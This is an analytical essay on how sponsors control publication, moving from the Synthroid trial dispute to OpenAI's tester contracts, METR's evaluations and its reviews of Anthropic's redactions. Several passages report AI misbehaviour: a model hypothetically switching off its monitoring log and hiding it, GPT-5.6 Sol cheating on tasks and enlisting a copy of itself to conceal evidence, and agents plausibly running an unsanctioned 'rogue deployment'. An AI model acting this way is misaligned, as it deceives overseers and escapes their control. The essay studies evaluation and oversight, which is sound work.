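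Boots Pharmaceuticals took over Flint and sent staff to inspect the work about three times a year. Patients took four preparations in random order, each for at least six weeks, and neither the main investigators nor the statisticians knew which was which. Dong had sent Boots the results by the end of 1990. All four were bioequivalent, meaning they delivered the hormone into the blood in similar amounts and at a similar rate. Dong and her colleagues later estimated that patients could save $356 million a year, a figure that, according to the Los Angeles Times (1997), assumed half of the 15 million yearly prescriptions would be for generic versions.

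Over the next four years Boots sent Dong and UCSF's leaders scores of objections about the selection of patients, the reliability of the blood tests, the statistics and unspecified ethical problems. UCSF investigated twice and found only minor, easily corrected problems. Boots had agreed in advance to the statistical methods it now criticised. When the university asked for specific ethical allegations to investigate, Boots did not reply.

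Dong submitted the paper to *JAMA* in April 1994. After five reviewers read it, the journal accepted it that November and scheduled it for 25 January 1995. Dong withdrew it twelve days before that date. One university lawyer had told her that the clause was unlikely to cause trouble because such contracts had never prevented publication, but a different lawyer now told her that the university would not defend the authors if Boots sued. A buyer was negotiating to purchase Boots, and the university feared that the company could claim large damages if the paper reduced the sale price.

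BASF, a German chemical company, bought Boots's drug business for $1.4 billion in March 1995 and merged it into its subsidiary Knoll. That July, company employees published Dong's data without crediting her team, in a journal where one of them was an associate editor. They adjusted the data for patients' initial hormone levels, an adjustment Dong's team considered inappropriate, and concluded that the preparations were not therapeutically equivalent.

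The *Wall Street Journal* exposed the dispute in April 1996. In November the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) told Knoll it had broken the law by misbranding Synthroid, and noted that the company had not disclosed Dong's results. Later that month Knoll agreed to stop blocking the paper. *JAMA* published it in April 1997 with its content unchanged. *The Nation* reports that Synthroid users then brought a class action claiming Knoll had defrauded them of hundreds of millions of dollars, and that the company offered close to $100 million to settle.

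Knoll's president, Carter Eckert, had told the *Wall Street Journal* that he "stopped a flawed study that would have put millions of patients at risk," and the company denied threatening to sue. The scientific objection has some merit. Rennie concedes that although average levels of the hormone doctors use to monitor treatment were similar, individual patients' levels differed, so some doctors might hesitate to switch a patient already taking one brand. But this is a reason to publish a reply, which Knoll eventually did in the same issue as the paper. In a separate letter, it apologised for blocking publication.

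The delay lasted more than six years, which Rennie rounds up to seven. The consent clause directly explains only the last 27 months, after Dong withdrew the paper. For most of the time before that, Boots raised objections and Dong answered them, with no deadline for either. If the university's limit of 30 days plus 60 had run from the end of 1990, Boots's time would have expired by spring 1991.

### What the agreements allowed

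Gøtzsche, Hróbjartsson and colleagues looked for constraints on publication rights in the protocols of 44 company-initiated trials that Danish ethics committees approved in 1994 and 1995. In 22 of them, the sponsor owned the data, had to approve the manuscript, or both, and another 18 had other constraints. None of the published papers mentioned these terms. The findings appear in *Begraensninger i publikationsrettighederne i industriinitierede kliniske forsøg*, the Danish version of a letter that *JAMA* published in 2006. The researchers also examined 44 protocols from 2004. *Evidence About How Commercial Firms Control the Research They "Sponsor"* (2006), a blog post about the study, reports that sponsors had ownership or approval rights in 61% of these.

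*Industry attack on academics* (Gornall, 2009) describes how a national drug industry body publicly attacked the researchers' integrity and formally accused them of scientific misconduct. But the counts are hard to dismiss, because Kasenda and a different team later found similar constraints in a much larger sample.

Kasenda and colleagues read 647 protocols with industry involvement that six ethics committees in Switzerland, Germany and Canada had approved between 2000 and 2003. Companies sponsored 417 of the trials whose protocols mentioned an agreement on publication, and in 383 of those the company had the right to reject a manuscript or at least review it. The wording often did not make clear which right the company had, so the team counted the two together.

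Paludan-Müller, Ogden and colleagues (2021), in *Are investigators’ access to trial data and rights to publish restricted*, looked at 42 Danish trials that ethics committees approved in 2012 and 2013, 32 of them fully sponsored by companies. In 14 trials, the sponsor could comment on the text, but the investigators were free to ignore the comments. In 13, the investigators had to comply with the sponsor's comments, which comes close to giving the sponsor control of the text. In 21, the sponsor could delay publication.

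| Company-sponsored trials | Protocols | Sponsor owned the data or had to approve the paper | Any constraint on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark, 1994–95 | 44 | 50% | 91% |
| Switzerland, Germany and Canada, 2000–03 | 417 that mentioned an agreement | No separate count | 92% |
| Denmark, 2004 | 44 | 61% | 93% |
| Denmark, 2012–13 | 32 | 59% (ownership only) | 91% |

The figures in the last column include sponsors that could only read a draft. The ownership and approval figures are a better guide to how many sponsors could stop a paper, and they still cover at least half of the trials.

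### What sponsors did

Sponsors often did not use these powers. Gøtzsche and colleagues' sample from 1994 and 1995 included only trials that had led to a publication, so even the 22 sponsors with ownership or approval rights had allowed a paper to be published. For the same reason, the sample can't be used to estimate how often other sponsors blocked publication.

Kasenda and colleagues searched for a paper from every trial, so their data allow a rough comparison of publication rates. Of the 393 trials in which a company could reject or review manuscripts, 61% led to a journal article, compared with 72% of the 39 trials with no constraints. Companies blocking papers would produce a gap in this direction, but with only 39 trials in the second group, it could easily be due to chance. Investigators rather than companies sponsored most of those 39, though across the whole sample both kinds of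 trial were published at the same rate, 60%. The team did not ask investigators whether a sponsor had ever used its rights.

Rennie cites a survey by David Blumenthal and colleagues of about 2,100 life scientists, 410 of whom had delayed publishing results for more than six months. Of those 410, 28% (about 5% of everyone surveyed) gave slowing the spread of undesired results as a reason. It is unclear whether the scientists or their sponsors wanted this.

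Sponsors may rarely need a veto because they are already among the authors. *Sponsors' participation in conduct and reporting of industry trials* (Lundh, Krogsbøll and Gøtzsche, 2012) examined 69 company-sponsored trials published in *The Lancet* in 2008 and 2009. Company employees co-authored 56 of the papers, while only three sponsors relied on a right to approve the manuscript. The sponsor or a firm it hired analysed the data without the academics in 40 trials, and academics analysed the data independently in only two. Five protocols allowed the company to publish without the authors' approval, though no company seems to have done so.

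Many academics are content with this arrangement. *Collaboration between academics and industry in clinical trials* (Rasmussen, Bero and colleagues, 2018) studied 200 company-funded trials and surveyed their lead academic authors. The Scientist's *Industry Partners Extensively Involved in Trials They Fund* quotes the study's conclusion that academics consider the collaboration beneficial, although some report a loss of academic freedom.

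In other known disputes, companies applied pressure even though they had no effective veto. In 2000 Immune Response sued the University of California for $7 million after UCSF researchers published negative results for the company's experimental AIDS vaccine. The company had also withheld some of the data. The suit ended only after the university filed a counterclaim, arguing that the contract allowed the researchers to publish. Unlike Dong six years earlier, the researchers got their paper out, but a legal fight followed. The public hears about such cases because the researchers resisted, so any count may miss researchers who gave in quietly.

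### Remedies and their effects

Universities can refuse to sign restrictive agreements. Michelle Mello and colleagues surveyed 107 US medical schools in 2004. According to a summary by Kasenda and colleagues, about 85% would not approve a contract that let the sponsor revise manuscripts or decide whether to publish. The schools were stating their policies, so the survey doesn't show what they actually signed. Sponsors refused by one school could also turn to those that would approve such contracts. Rennie thought that some of Dong's colleagues feared companies would move their money to friendlier universities or commercial testing firms.

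Review periods with a fixed end, like the one in the brain tumour protocol, should prevent a company from objecting for four years, as Boots did. None of the studies of protocols measured whether these limits shorten delays.

Medical journals have leverage because investigators need to publish. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors advises authors to avoid agreements that interfere with their access to the data or their freedom to publish, and editors may refuse a paper if the sponsor controlled that freedom. But editors can do this only if they know about the agreement. Kasenda and colleagues found 25 papers whose authors implied that they had been free to publish, but the protocols for 18 of them contained a restriction. Editors could find such restrictions by asking for the protocol and the contract along with the paper.

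*JAMA* went further and required academics to analyse the data from company-sponsored trials independently. Lundh and colleagues report that fewer such trials appeared in the journal as a result, and that strict rules cost journals income because companies buy reprints of favourable papers. A strict rule at one journal may change where companies publish more than it changes how they run trials.

Trial registration deals with papers that never appear. Investigators or sponsors enter a trial in a public database before it starts, along with its design and the outcomes it will measure. *Recognising investigating and dealing with incomplete and biased reporting of clinical research* explains that positive results are more likely to reach full publication. Researchers have measured this bias in medicine, and registration helps to expose it. Psychiatric News (2005) reported an agreement between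 journals and drug companies to register all drug trials after the first phase of testing. Readers can see a registered trial's original design from the start, whereas the plans for Meta's 2020 study stayed private until each paper appeared.

Registration was still incomplete years later. Paludan-Müller and colleagues searched trial registries for 1,401 trials that Danish ethics committees had approved between January 2012 and March 2013, and could not find 794 of them (57%). The 57% figure probably overstates the problem, because the committees' website gave little information for matching trials to registry entries.

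The usefulness of a register entry also depends on the trial protocol behind it. When researchers requested the full protocols of Danish trials under freedom of information law, they received 17 of 34 commercial protocols without redactions, compared with 34 of 36 non-commercial ones, according to the Journal for Clinical Studies. Redactions were most common in the sections on how outcomes were defined and how side effects were detected and analysed. Readers need these sections to check a published claim.

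Registering a trial in advance also does not change who decides what the paper says. *Safety and efficacy of intradiscal nucleus pulposus allograft versus sham* (Deer, Nunley and colleagues, 2026) describes a preregistered trial of a back pain treatment. The manufacturer pays for the trial and takes part in analysing the data, writing the report and deciding whether to submit it.

A US law of 2007 gets around that problem by requiring the sponsors of many trials to post summary results in the public register, usually within a year of collecting the main data. A company can still delay or block the investigators' paper, but if it obeys the law, the main numbers will become public anyway. Had such a rule existed in 1991, doctors could have read Dong's results while Boots disputed them.

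### What carries over to AI models

An AI developer has much the same incentive as Boots to hold back an unfavourable finding. The incentive is strongest when a lot of money depends on the product's reputation, as it did during the Boots takeover and could during a developer's model launch or share sale. If a contract lets a developer block reports, the developer's record of never having done so is therefore weak reassurance, as was the similar record that UCSF's first lawyer relied on.

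A fixed time limit on review also suits AI research, and it should cover comments as well as formal objections. It would have to be shorter than in medicine, because an AI model may have changed after ninety days, whereas a delay that long matters little for a pill that has been on sale since 1958.

Registration would probably work better for model access than it has for trials. In Denmark, ethics committees approved the trials, but researchers had to look for them in separate registries. An authority that grants access to a model could publish the registry entry itself, as Digital Services Coordinators do for platform data, and include the assessor's plan and the report's due date.

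A drug company can demand a say over publication as a condition of funding a trial, and it can take the trial elsewhere if a university refuses. *Research integrity and pharmaceutical industry sponsorship* argues that governments would save money and treat patients better by investing in trials and academic trial centres themselves. Mandated access to AI models, by contrast, need not depend on the developer's money. Where it doesn't, the developer can't threaten to withdraw funding to get a veto over publication. But if the law lets the developer choose and pay its assessor, the developer regains much of a trial sponsor's bargaining power.

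A developer without a paid role in the research would also lack the less visible influence that drug companies have as co-authors and analysts. Its main way to influence what the public reads would then be formal rights to review, redact or delay the report, so developers may fight harder over those rights than drug companies have had to.

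## OpenAI's contract terms for outside testers and the METR report on GPT-5

The contract that Betty Dong signed let a drug company block her paper by withholding written consent. OpenAI has used a similar clause with outside organisations that test its models before release, and it published some of the wording in November 2025. The best-documented report produced under such terms is the GPT-5 report by METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests whether AI models could do dangerous things on their own. OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve the report before it came out in August 2025.

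### Early tests of GPT-4 and Claude

Beth Barnes founded METR in 2022 after three years as a researcher at OpenAI, partly because she thought a neutral organisation should develop tests of this kind. According to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*, METR began as ARC Evals, part of the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, and became independent in December 2023.

In March 2023 ARC Evals, now called METR, reported on early versions of GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. Some people mistook this work for an audit, and METR later published a correction. It had worked entirely under NDA, with no right or responsibility to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. Nobody had formally agreed that the findings would inform the decision to release the models. Its access was also too limited for a proper evaluation. It could not train GPT-4 further and never had the version that OpenAI released.

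ARC Evals had no right to publish, so it presumably needed the companies' agreement for what it did report. Because there was also no duty to publish, the public cannot tell what a tester's silence means.

### The licence to publish

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains how the company works with outside testers, and its appendix reproduces excerpts from their contracts that it calls illustrative. The excerpts seem to come from at least two agreements, because some call the tester a "Supplier" and another uses "Researcher" and "Receiving Party".

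The supplier agreement starts from the possibility that OpenAI owns the tester's work. The tester either keeps the right to use its own results for research, publication and teaching, or gets that right back from OpenAI as a licence. In both cases three conditions apply:

- The use is not commercial.
- It reveals none of OpenAI's confidential information, unless OpenAI has permitted this in writing beforehand.
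- The tester submits the work for "review and approval in writing prior to any publication or disclosure."

The last condition gives OpenAI a right of approval. The excerpt contains no standard for OpenAI's decision, no deadline for its answer, and no provision that silence counts as consent. OpenAI could therefore delay a report indefinitely without ever refusing it. The ordinary meaning of "disclosure" is also broader than publication, and would include a private warning to a regulator or to another developer whose model might have the same fault. OpenAI published only excerpts, so the full contracts may contain a deadline or a further exception.

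### What counts as confidential

The supplier agreement also makes the tester's findings confidential, so approval matters more than it otherwise would. Its definition of confidential information covers the usual material, which is information about OpenAI's business, finances, products, customers, technology and research that the tester comes across during the work, but it also includes the tester's own work product and the terms of the agreement.

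Because the work product is confidential, a tester must keep its own conclusions secret from the moment it reaches them. It needs OpenAI's permission to publish even a report that contains no trade secrets. The exceptions are for information that is already public, that the tester can show it already had, or that it properly received from someone else, so they don't cover new findings.

Because the contract's terms are confidential, a tester needs OpenAI's permission to tell readers that it has given the company a right to approve what it publishes. If OpenAI blocks a report, the tester can't explain why nothing appeared, so the public may not learn that it was blocked. In practice OpenAI has been more open than its contract requires, since it published these excerpts and allowed METR to describe the approval right in its reports.

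The licence also treats "Non-Public Models" as confidential, along with their outputs and anything the tester made or discovered by using them. A model is non-public if OpenAI has not released it to the general public by the tester's proposed publication date. But the definition also covers "versions and snapshots" of models, and testers often get a snapshot saved during training or a special variant that answers harmful requests. That exact version may never be released, so it may stay confidential even after the public gets a model of the same name.

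### The milder agreement

The excerpt that uses the term "Researcher" is less restrictive for the tester. Under it, confidentiality ends two years after OpenAI discloses the information, except for trade secrets, which stay confidential for as long as they remain trade secrets.

Two years is a long time in this field. METR's list of its own evaluations goes from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 in slightly less. The trade-secret exception could make the wait much longer. A trade secret is, roughly, information that is valuable because competitors don't have it and that its owner takes care to protect. That definition easily covers an unpublished training method but fits a flaw in a model less naturally, although a lawyer could argue that competitors would pay to know which methods produce the flaw. If the excerpt is representative, a tester who disagrees with OpenAI about whether a finding is a trade secret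 would have to risk a lawsuit to publish it, and that prospect made Dong withdraw her paper.

The agreement exempts noncommercial research and academic publications if OpenAI has approved the material in writing or if the results come from a version of the technology that OpenAI has made generally available. The second exemption expressly excludes results from any other version.

A tester may also disclose what a law or court order requires, provided it tries to limit the disclosure and lets OpenAI take part in the proceedings. This exception would let a tester answer a subpoena, but not approach a regulator on its own initiative.

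### A flaw in an unreleased model

Suppose in March a tester examines a snapshot of an unreleased model that writes and runs code. The tester finds that the model sometimes switches off the log its operators use to monitor it, then hides that it did. The tester wants to publish the finding as noncommercial research.

| | Supplier agreement | Researcher agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | Only with OpenAI's written approval | Only with OpenAI's written approval |
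| After release of the version tested | Only with approval | Free to publish |
| After release of a different version | Only with approval | Free to publish new tests of the public version; the original results still need approval |
| If OpenAI never releases the model | Only with approval, and the excerpts set no end date | Approval needed for two years, or longer for a trade secret |

Under the supplier agreement, a model's outputs are no longer "non-public" once the model is released, but the tester's work product stays confidential and the approval clause still applies to every publication.

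Under the researcher agreement, a tester can publish a flaw that is still present when the model is released, by buying access like anyone else and repeating the experiment. But OpenAI may have fixed the flaw by then, perhaps because the tester reported it. The repeated test then won't find it, and for two years the tester can't reveal that an earlier snapshot hid its actions. This does little harm to customers, since the product they use no longer has the flaw. It does more harm to other researchers, who don't learn that the training process produced a model that deceived its operators and might produce another.

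Some tests also can't be repeated from outside. If the tester spotted the concealment by reading the model's raw reasoning, and the public version shows only a summary, the tester may be unable to find the same evidence again.

The worst case for the public is a model that never goes on sale but that its developer may still use internally, to write code or do research. METR's evaluations concentrate on two dangers that can arise before any public release: AI that greatly speeds up AI research and AI that escapes its developer's control. Nobody outside the company can test an unreleased model independently, so an outside assessor's report may be the only evidence available. Both agreements nonetheless give OpenAI more control over a report on such a model than over one on a product that anyone can examine.

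### METR's report on GPT-5

METR tested GPT-5 before release and published its report on 7 August 2025. It considered whether GPT-5, or models a moderate step beyond it, could make AI research more than ten times faster, or gather resources and keep running while evading shutdown. It judged both very unlikely unless progress broke sharply from its trend or OpenAI changed how it built or used the models. GPT-5 succeeded about half the time on programming tasks that take a skilled person 2 hours and 17 minutes.

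In a note on independence at the top of its GPT-5 report, METR disclosed that it had worked under a standard NDA and that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve the post because OpenAI had shared sensitive information. METR used the same note in November 2025 for its next report, on the coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and described the arrangement in detail in a footnote. METR and OpenAI had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check for confidential information and intellectual property, not approve conclusions about safety. OpenAI could still have legally blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, though METR was free to publish anything based only on access that had since become public.

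These terms resemble the researcher agreement more than the supplier agreement. METR rightly concluded from them that readers should not treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability". It still supported the arrangement as a way to try out methods of outside evaluation without the friction of a formal oversight role.

On LessWrong, a discussion forum, METR's Lucas Sato listed the material that METR had redacted from the GPT-5 report:

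- further details and the exact language of an "assurance checklist"
- some longer extracts from the model's reasoning
- some context about an interim report that METR had sent to OpenAI on 1 August

Sato added that none of the redactions affected METR's conclusions or tone. Together with the list, this is a good redaction statement by the standards of the field, because readers can learn from it what kind of material is missing and whether it mattered.

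The redactions to the checklist left METR's conclusion unchanged but made it harder to check. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), the answers to the checklist's questions, which covered matters only OpenAI could know, made METR more confident that its measurements of GPT-5 were not misleading. Part of METR's argument therefore rested on statements whose exact wording readers could not see.

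The November report gives more detail about such statements in a summary table. OpenAI said, for example, that it had put no direct training pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning. METR assumed the statements were true without verifying them. For METR's forecast that OpenAI's models would stay below 20 hours on its measure of task length for the next six months, the table records only that OpenAI "shared confidential information related to our assumptions." METR's own projection was 13 hours and 25 minutes. It believed the confidential information justified the higher figure as a cautious limit, but readers cannot check this.

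METR's assurance that the review did no damage is weakened by the fact that OpenAI had to approve the document containing it. A sceptic might add that approval would be more reassuring if the finding had been unwelcome, since OpenAI had little reason to interfere with a report that its new model was low-risk. Still, METR could have refused to publish a false assurance, and Sato repeated it in his own name. OpenAI also approved a footnote cautioning against relying on the report as oversight, which it would probably have cut if it had wanted to control the tone.

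OpenAI cites METR's GPT-5 report as an example of work published after OpenAI's review, along with Apollo Research's report on OpenAI's o1 model and an assessment of GPT-5 by Irregular, which tests models' hacking abilities. These examples show that testers do get approval to publish, but not how often OpenAI has refused it or how often a tester has dropped a finding because it expected a refusal.

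The reviews were at least quick. METR published its GPT-5 report six days after sending OpenAI the interim version, and its November report five days after sending a draft. By contrast, Boots spent four years objecting to Dong's results. If OpenAI can review a technical report within a week, it should have little trouble meeting a short contractual deadline.

### The independence notes in 2026

The terms had not visibly changed by June 2026, when METR (2026) published its summary on GPT-5.6 Sol. The independence note is identical, and the footnote differs by only a few words. The findings are much less favourable to OpenAI than those in the GPT-5 report. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. OpenAI had also told METR about incidents in which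 the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

OpenAI approved all of this for publication, which is better evidence of its restraint than anything in the GPT-5 report. METR's overall verdict was still favourable. METR did not think the model could fully automate AI research, and it took the visible misbehaviour as a sign that OpenAI would also catch worse misbehaviour.

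The evidence METR used to reach that verdict shows how OpenAI's approval right could block a warning. METR's main measurement depended heavily on how it treated cheating. If cheating counted as failure, the model could complete tasks of about 11 hours half the time; if it counted as success, the figure rose above 270 hours. METR considered neither figure robust and relied instead on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. If those scores had pointed to a dangerous jump in ability, a warning based on them would have relied on OpenAI's information, and OpenAI could have blocked it if the scores were not yet public.

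METR (2026) describes a different procedure for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. METR worked under an unpaid agreement and drafted a summary that Anthropic could review and edit. METR approved the final text, and Anthropic published it in the model's system card, the document in which a developer describes a model and its tests.

METR doesn't have to sign words it disagrees with. But a right to edit goes further than a right to redact in one respect, because the developer can rephrase a finding as well as remove it. Readers of a jointly agreed text can't tell which sentences the assessor would have written differently. Such a text is closer to the clinical trials in which company employees were co-authors than to a report by an outsider. How much power Anthropic had depends on whether METR could have published its own draft if the two had failed to agree.

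The summary notes that METR had ten business days of access, used five tasks, and did not try to verify whether the model met any particular threshold in Anthropic's policies. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) states in its opening summary that the company's internal measures do not show AI doubling its pace of development, and that external testing "produced findings consistent with this determination." Findings can be consistent with a determination without confirming it, but someone who reads only the opening summary could easily miss the difference.

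### Research on public models

Most academics who study these models don't need a pre-release contract. OpenAI and Anthropic both run programmes that give researchers free credits to use models through the ordinary API. The credits make research cheaper, but they don't provide the unreleased snapshots or internal information that the contracts above protect. OpenAI's researcher agreement makes the same distinction by exempting results obtained with generally available models.

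METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports between March 2023 and September 2026, including three done without the developer's involvement. All three were on models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba, which publish the weights of many of their models.

Anthropic's newer programme for outside evaluators, which is separate from its credits for academics, ties publication rights to tiers of access. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story from October 2026, reports that evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Evaluators in the upper two tiers receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may publicly challenge. One would expect the reverse if approval served only to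 protect secrets, since the evaluators who see the least have the least to leak. Anthropic may trust established partners more. It says it will consider expanding the rights of SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the lowest tier, once SecureBio has reviewed a chapter of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report.

### Whether OpenAI's reasons require a veto

OpenAI says it reviews and approves publications to ensure confidentiality and factual accuracy. It also says it never makes payment depend on the results of an assessment.

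Accuracy is a good reason for OpenAI to see a draft, because the company knows things about its models that a tester can't discover in two weeks. During the November 2025 evaluation, METR learned that a bug might have affected the version it was testing, and it collected its main results again two days before sending OpenAI a draft. This valuable correction didn't require OpenAI to have any power over the text. METR needed only the information and a reason to act on it, and any tester that cares about its reputation has such a reason.

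Letting a developer block publication over accuracy also makes it the judge of disputes about its own product. In 2025, OpenAI asked outside experts to review how it had tested gpt-oss, a model whose weights it was about to publish. The experts could not stop OpenAI from publishing. OpenAI adopted some of their recommendations, recorded which ones, and gave its reasons for rejecting the others. A tester could treat OpenAI's comments the same way, without giving it a veto.

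Confidentiality is a stronger argument, because a published secret can't be taken back. Assessors take their own precautions. METR (2026) describes sorting information into six levels. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's model they are testing, and they refer to it by a codename. Such measures prevent leaks during the work but don't determine what belongs in the final report. An assessor may honestly fail to see that a competitor could learn how OpenAI trained its model from a harmless-looking figure.

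A right to redact deals with this, as long as the contract lists what OpenAI may remove. Redaction is harder when the confidential information is also evidence of a risk. According to the Reuters story, information that companies regard as crucial intellectual property can be relevant to a model's risks, and this has already led to disputes. If a tester thinks a model is dangerous because of an unpublished training method, OpenAI could fairly ask it not to describe the method. The report would then contain a warning but omit much of the evidence for it. Readers would find that unsatisfying, but they would know about the warning and could ask a regulator to investigate it, whereas they would not learn of it at all if OpenAI vetoed the report.

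The policy on payment removes one incentive for a tester to write a favourable report, but it doesn't affect what happens to an unfavourable one. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, only access and free use of the models, but it still needed OpenAI's approval.

The informal understanding between METR and OpenAI is perhaps the best argument against the approval right. If OpenAI's staff check only for confidential information, a contract limiting them to that check would take away no power the company currently uses. It would also bind people who never took part in the understanding, such as a later owner. Dong signed her contract with Flint, but Flint's later owner, Boots, fought her over publication.

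OpenAI might answer that it needs a reserve power for unforeseen cases. That argument deserves to be taken seriously for hazardous results, but as a general rule it is hard to reconcile with the terms OpenAI and Anthropic have since accepted. Anthropic's October 2026 arrangement with METR gives it no veto over findings about risk, only narrowly defined redactions. The following month, Apollo Research's terms for working inside OpenAI, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, let the company request redactions of confidential information, "but not simply because a finding is unfavorable."

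## METR's 2026 Frontier Risk Report and its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

OpenAI had to approve METR's GPT-5 report before METR could publish it. In 2026, two kinds of voluntary arrangement gave METR a stronger position. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had no right to approve the published text of METR's joint report on them. In a series of reviews of Anthropic's own risk reports, METR read passages that Anthropic had withheld from the public and commented on whether withholding them was justified.

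### How METR produced the Frontier Risk Report

Outside evaluators usually examine one model around the time of its release. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, METR instead examined four companies over one month, from 16 February to 16 March. It wanted to know what could go wrong with the AI agents that these companies use internally. The work went through four stages:

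1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, which are the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. It also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how the company used and monitored AI, and how fast progress was.
2. METR wrote a private report for each company.
3. Each company decided which of its non-public information METR could publish.
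4. METR wrote the public report and sent the companies a draft one week before the planned publication date.

METR told the companies that it was sending the draft as notice, not for their approval. It made minor edits for accuracy and added some information in response to their comments. METR concluded that internal agents could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have protected it against a determined effort to shut it down.

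METR calls the lack of an approval right a meaningful improvement on its earlier agreements, and it was, because no company could block a conclusion it disliked. But at the third stage each company still controlled the disclosure of its own information, a power broad enough to work much like a veto. That power was weaker here because METR had evidence the companies didn't control, such as its own tests of public models, and could tell readers when something important was missing.

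### What the companies could still influence

METR warned that it had not designed the pilot "to provide robust accountability", and it disclosed several ways the companies could still shape the result.

The most serious problem is that a company could withdraw without this being announced, until it approved some of its non-public information for publication. Approval came after the private reports, so a company could read what METR thought of it before deciding whether to stay.

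Readers can't tell whether any company used this option. The report covers four companies, but METR might have started with more. If it had started with six and the two with the weakest monitoring had left, everything METR wrote about the other four could be accurate and the industry would still look safer than it was. The option could also affect the report even if no company used it. While negotiating redactions, METR had a reason to keep each company content, because a withdrawal would have meant losing a quarter of its material.

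METR could argue that there was no established template for such a project and that the companies were free to refuse. It says it offered the silent exit partly because its work depends on good relationships with them, which is a fair reason in a voluntary pilot. Even so, METR could have asked the companies to let it name them at the start, so that they could still withdraw, but not unnoticed.

The report also does not mark every redaction. The companies could remove or anonymise any non-public information about themselves, and METR noted these changes only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR acknowledges that a number of interesting details supporting its key claims were left out without a note. Where those claims were worrying, the published report probably seems less worrying than the evidence METR saw.

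By contrast, anonymising a detail spreads suspicion across all the participants. If a report describes a lapse at one unnamed company out of four, a reader with no other information has to give each a one-in-four chance of being responsible. This benefits the company at fault at the expense of the other three.

METR also set what it calls a "relatively high bar" for contesting redactions. This is reasonable for any single detail, but many small redactions can together hide a pattern. For example, if a company removed ten minor examples of staff ignoring a monitoring alert, each might be too minor to dispute on its own.

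METR sometimes left out an unflattering claim because it was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment. A careful author would often cut such a claim anyway, but doing so creates bias if flattering claims with the same weaknesses stay in, and METR mentions omitting only unflattering ones. Readers can't detect these omissions because they leave no redactions in the published text.

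Finally, METR tried not to invite pointed comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety. Readers therefore learn about the industry as a whole but not much about which company is furthest behind, so customers and regulators can't easily press that company to improve. But a company that expected to come last might have refused to take part in a ranking, so METR may have got more evidence by not ranking them.

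All of these choices tend to favour the companies. METR stands by its conclusions despite them, and it deserves credit for publishing the list, since few readers would have guessed most of its contents. But readers can't tell from the list how far to adjust the findings. As a reader commented on METR's Substack summary, the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation, and removing the veto did not change this imbalance.

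### What METR said about Anthropic's redactions

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports were narrower. Anthropic wrote a report arguing that a particular risk from its models was low, and METR assessed the argument. The first report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), covered the risk that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 would act on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. It described itself as practice for obligations that might later apply under the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for managing dangerous AI capabilities.

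Anthropic removed some passages from the public version. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), it gave METR both the full text and the redacted one, and asked METR to comment publicly on the redactions without revealing anything confidential. METR assessed them on four points:

- what kind of material Anthropic had removed, and how much
- whether its public reasons for removing the material were justified
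- whether the redactions struck a reasonable balance between Anthropic's interests and the public's interest in transparency
- whether the missing material affected any of METR's disagreements with the report

The redactions were fairly small and covered technical details of how Anthropic filters training data and trains its models, how its models differ from one generation to the next, and the status of internal research. Anthropic marked each redaction where it occurred and gave two general reasons, both of which METR agreed with: preventing misuse and protecting commercially sensitive information.

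METR considered only two pieces of the missing information material: an estimate of how much more "effective compute" (a measure combining computing power with improvements in algorithms) had gone into Opus 4 than into an earlier model, and details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. METR had relied on this information to judge what Opus 4 could do and whether the report's conclusions also applied to Opus 4.1, though it said it could not directly verify the compute estimate. It recommended that Anthropic summarise what it had removed, and Anthropic states in the final report that METR received the information. Readers therefore know what kind of evidence is missing and who has seen it, but not what it shows.

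The next report, on Claude Opus 4.6, had five redactions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), published in March, agrees that disclosing the five passages would have cost Anthropic something without significantly improving the public's understanding of the risk. METR did have some minor disagreements:

| Anthropic's stated reason | Redactions | METR's comment |
|---|---|---|
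| Intellectual property protection | 4 | One passage contained no intellectual property, though it was commercially sensitive |
| Public safety | 1 | "Public safety and operational security" would be a better label |

METR also thought that Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little downside. These are minor points, but they provide some evidence that METR checked the passages individually, which a general statement of approval would not.

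In May, METR reviewed the section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that covers the danger of AI automating research and development. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), there were no specific redactions to assess this time.

A developer can also leave information out of a report without redacting anything. While preparing the March review, METR asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions. Some answers led METR to drop or soften an objection, and it marked the dropped ones as resolved by private correspondence. METR did not assess whether each private answer should have been in Anthropic's report, but it published a few of them itself. For example, it reported that Anthropic's automated scan for training tasks that might reward power-seeking had failed to run on 4% of the tasks, and that staff had then done a basic check of those.

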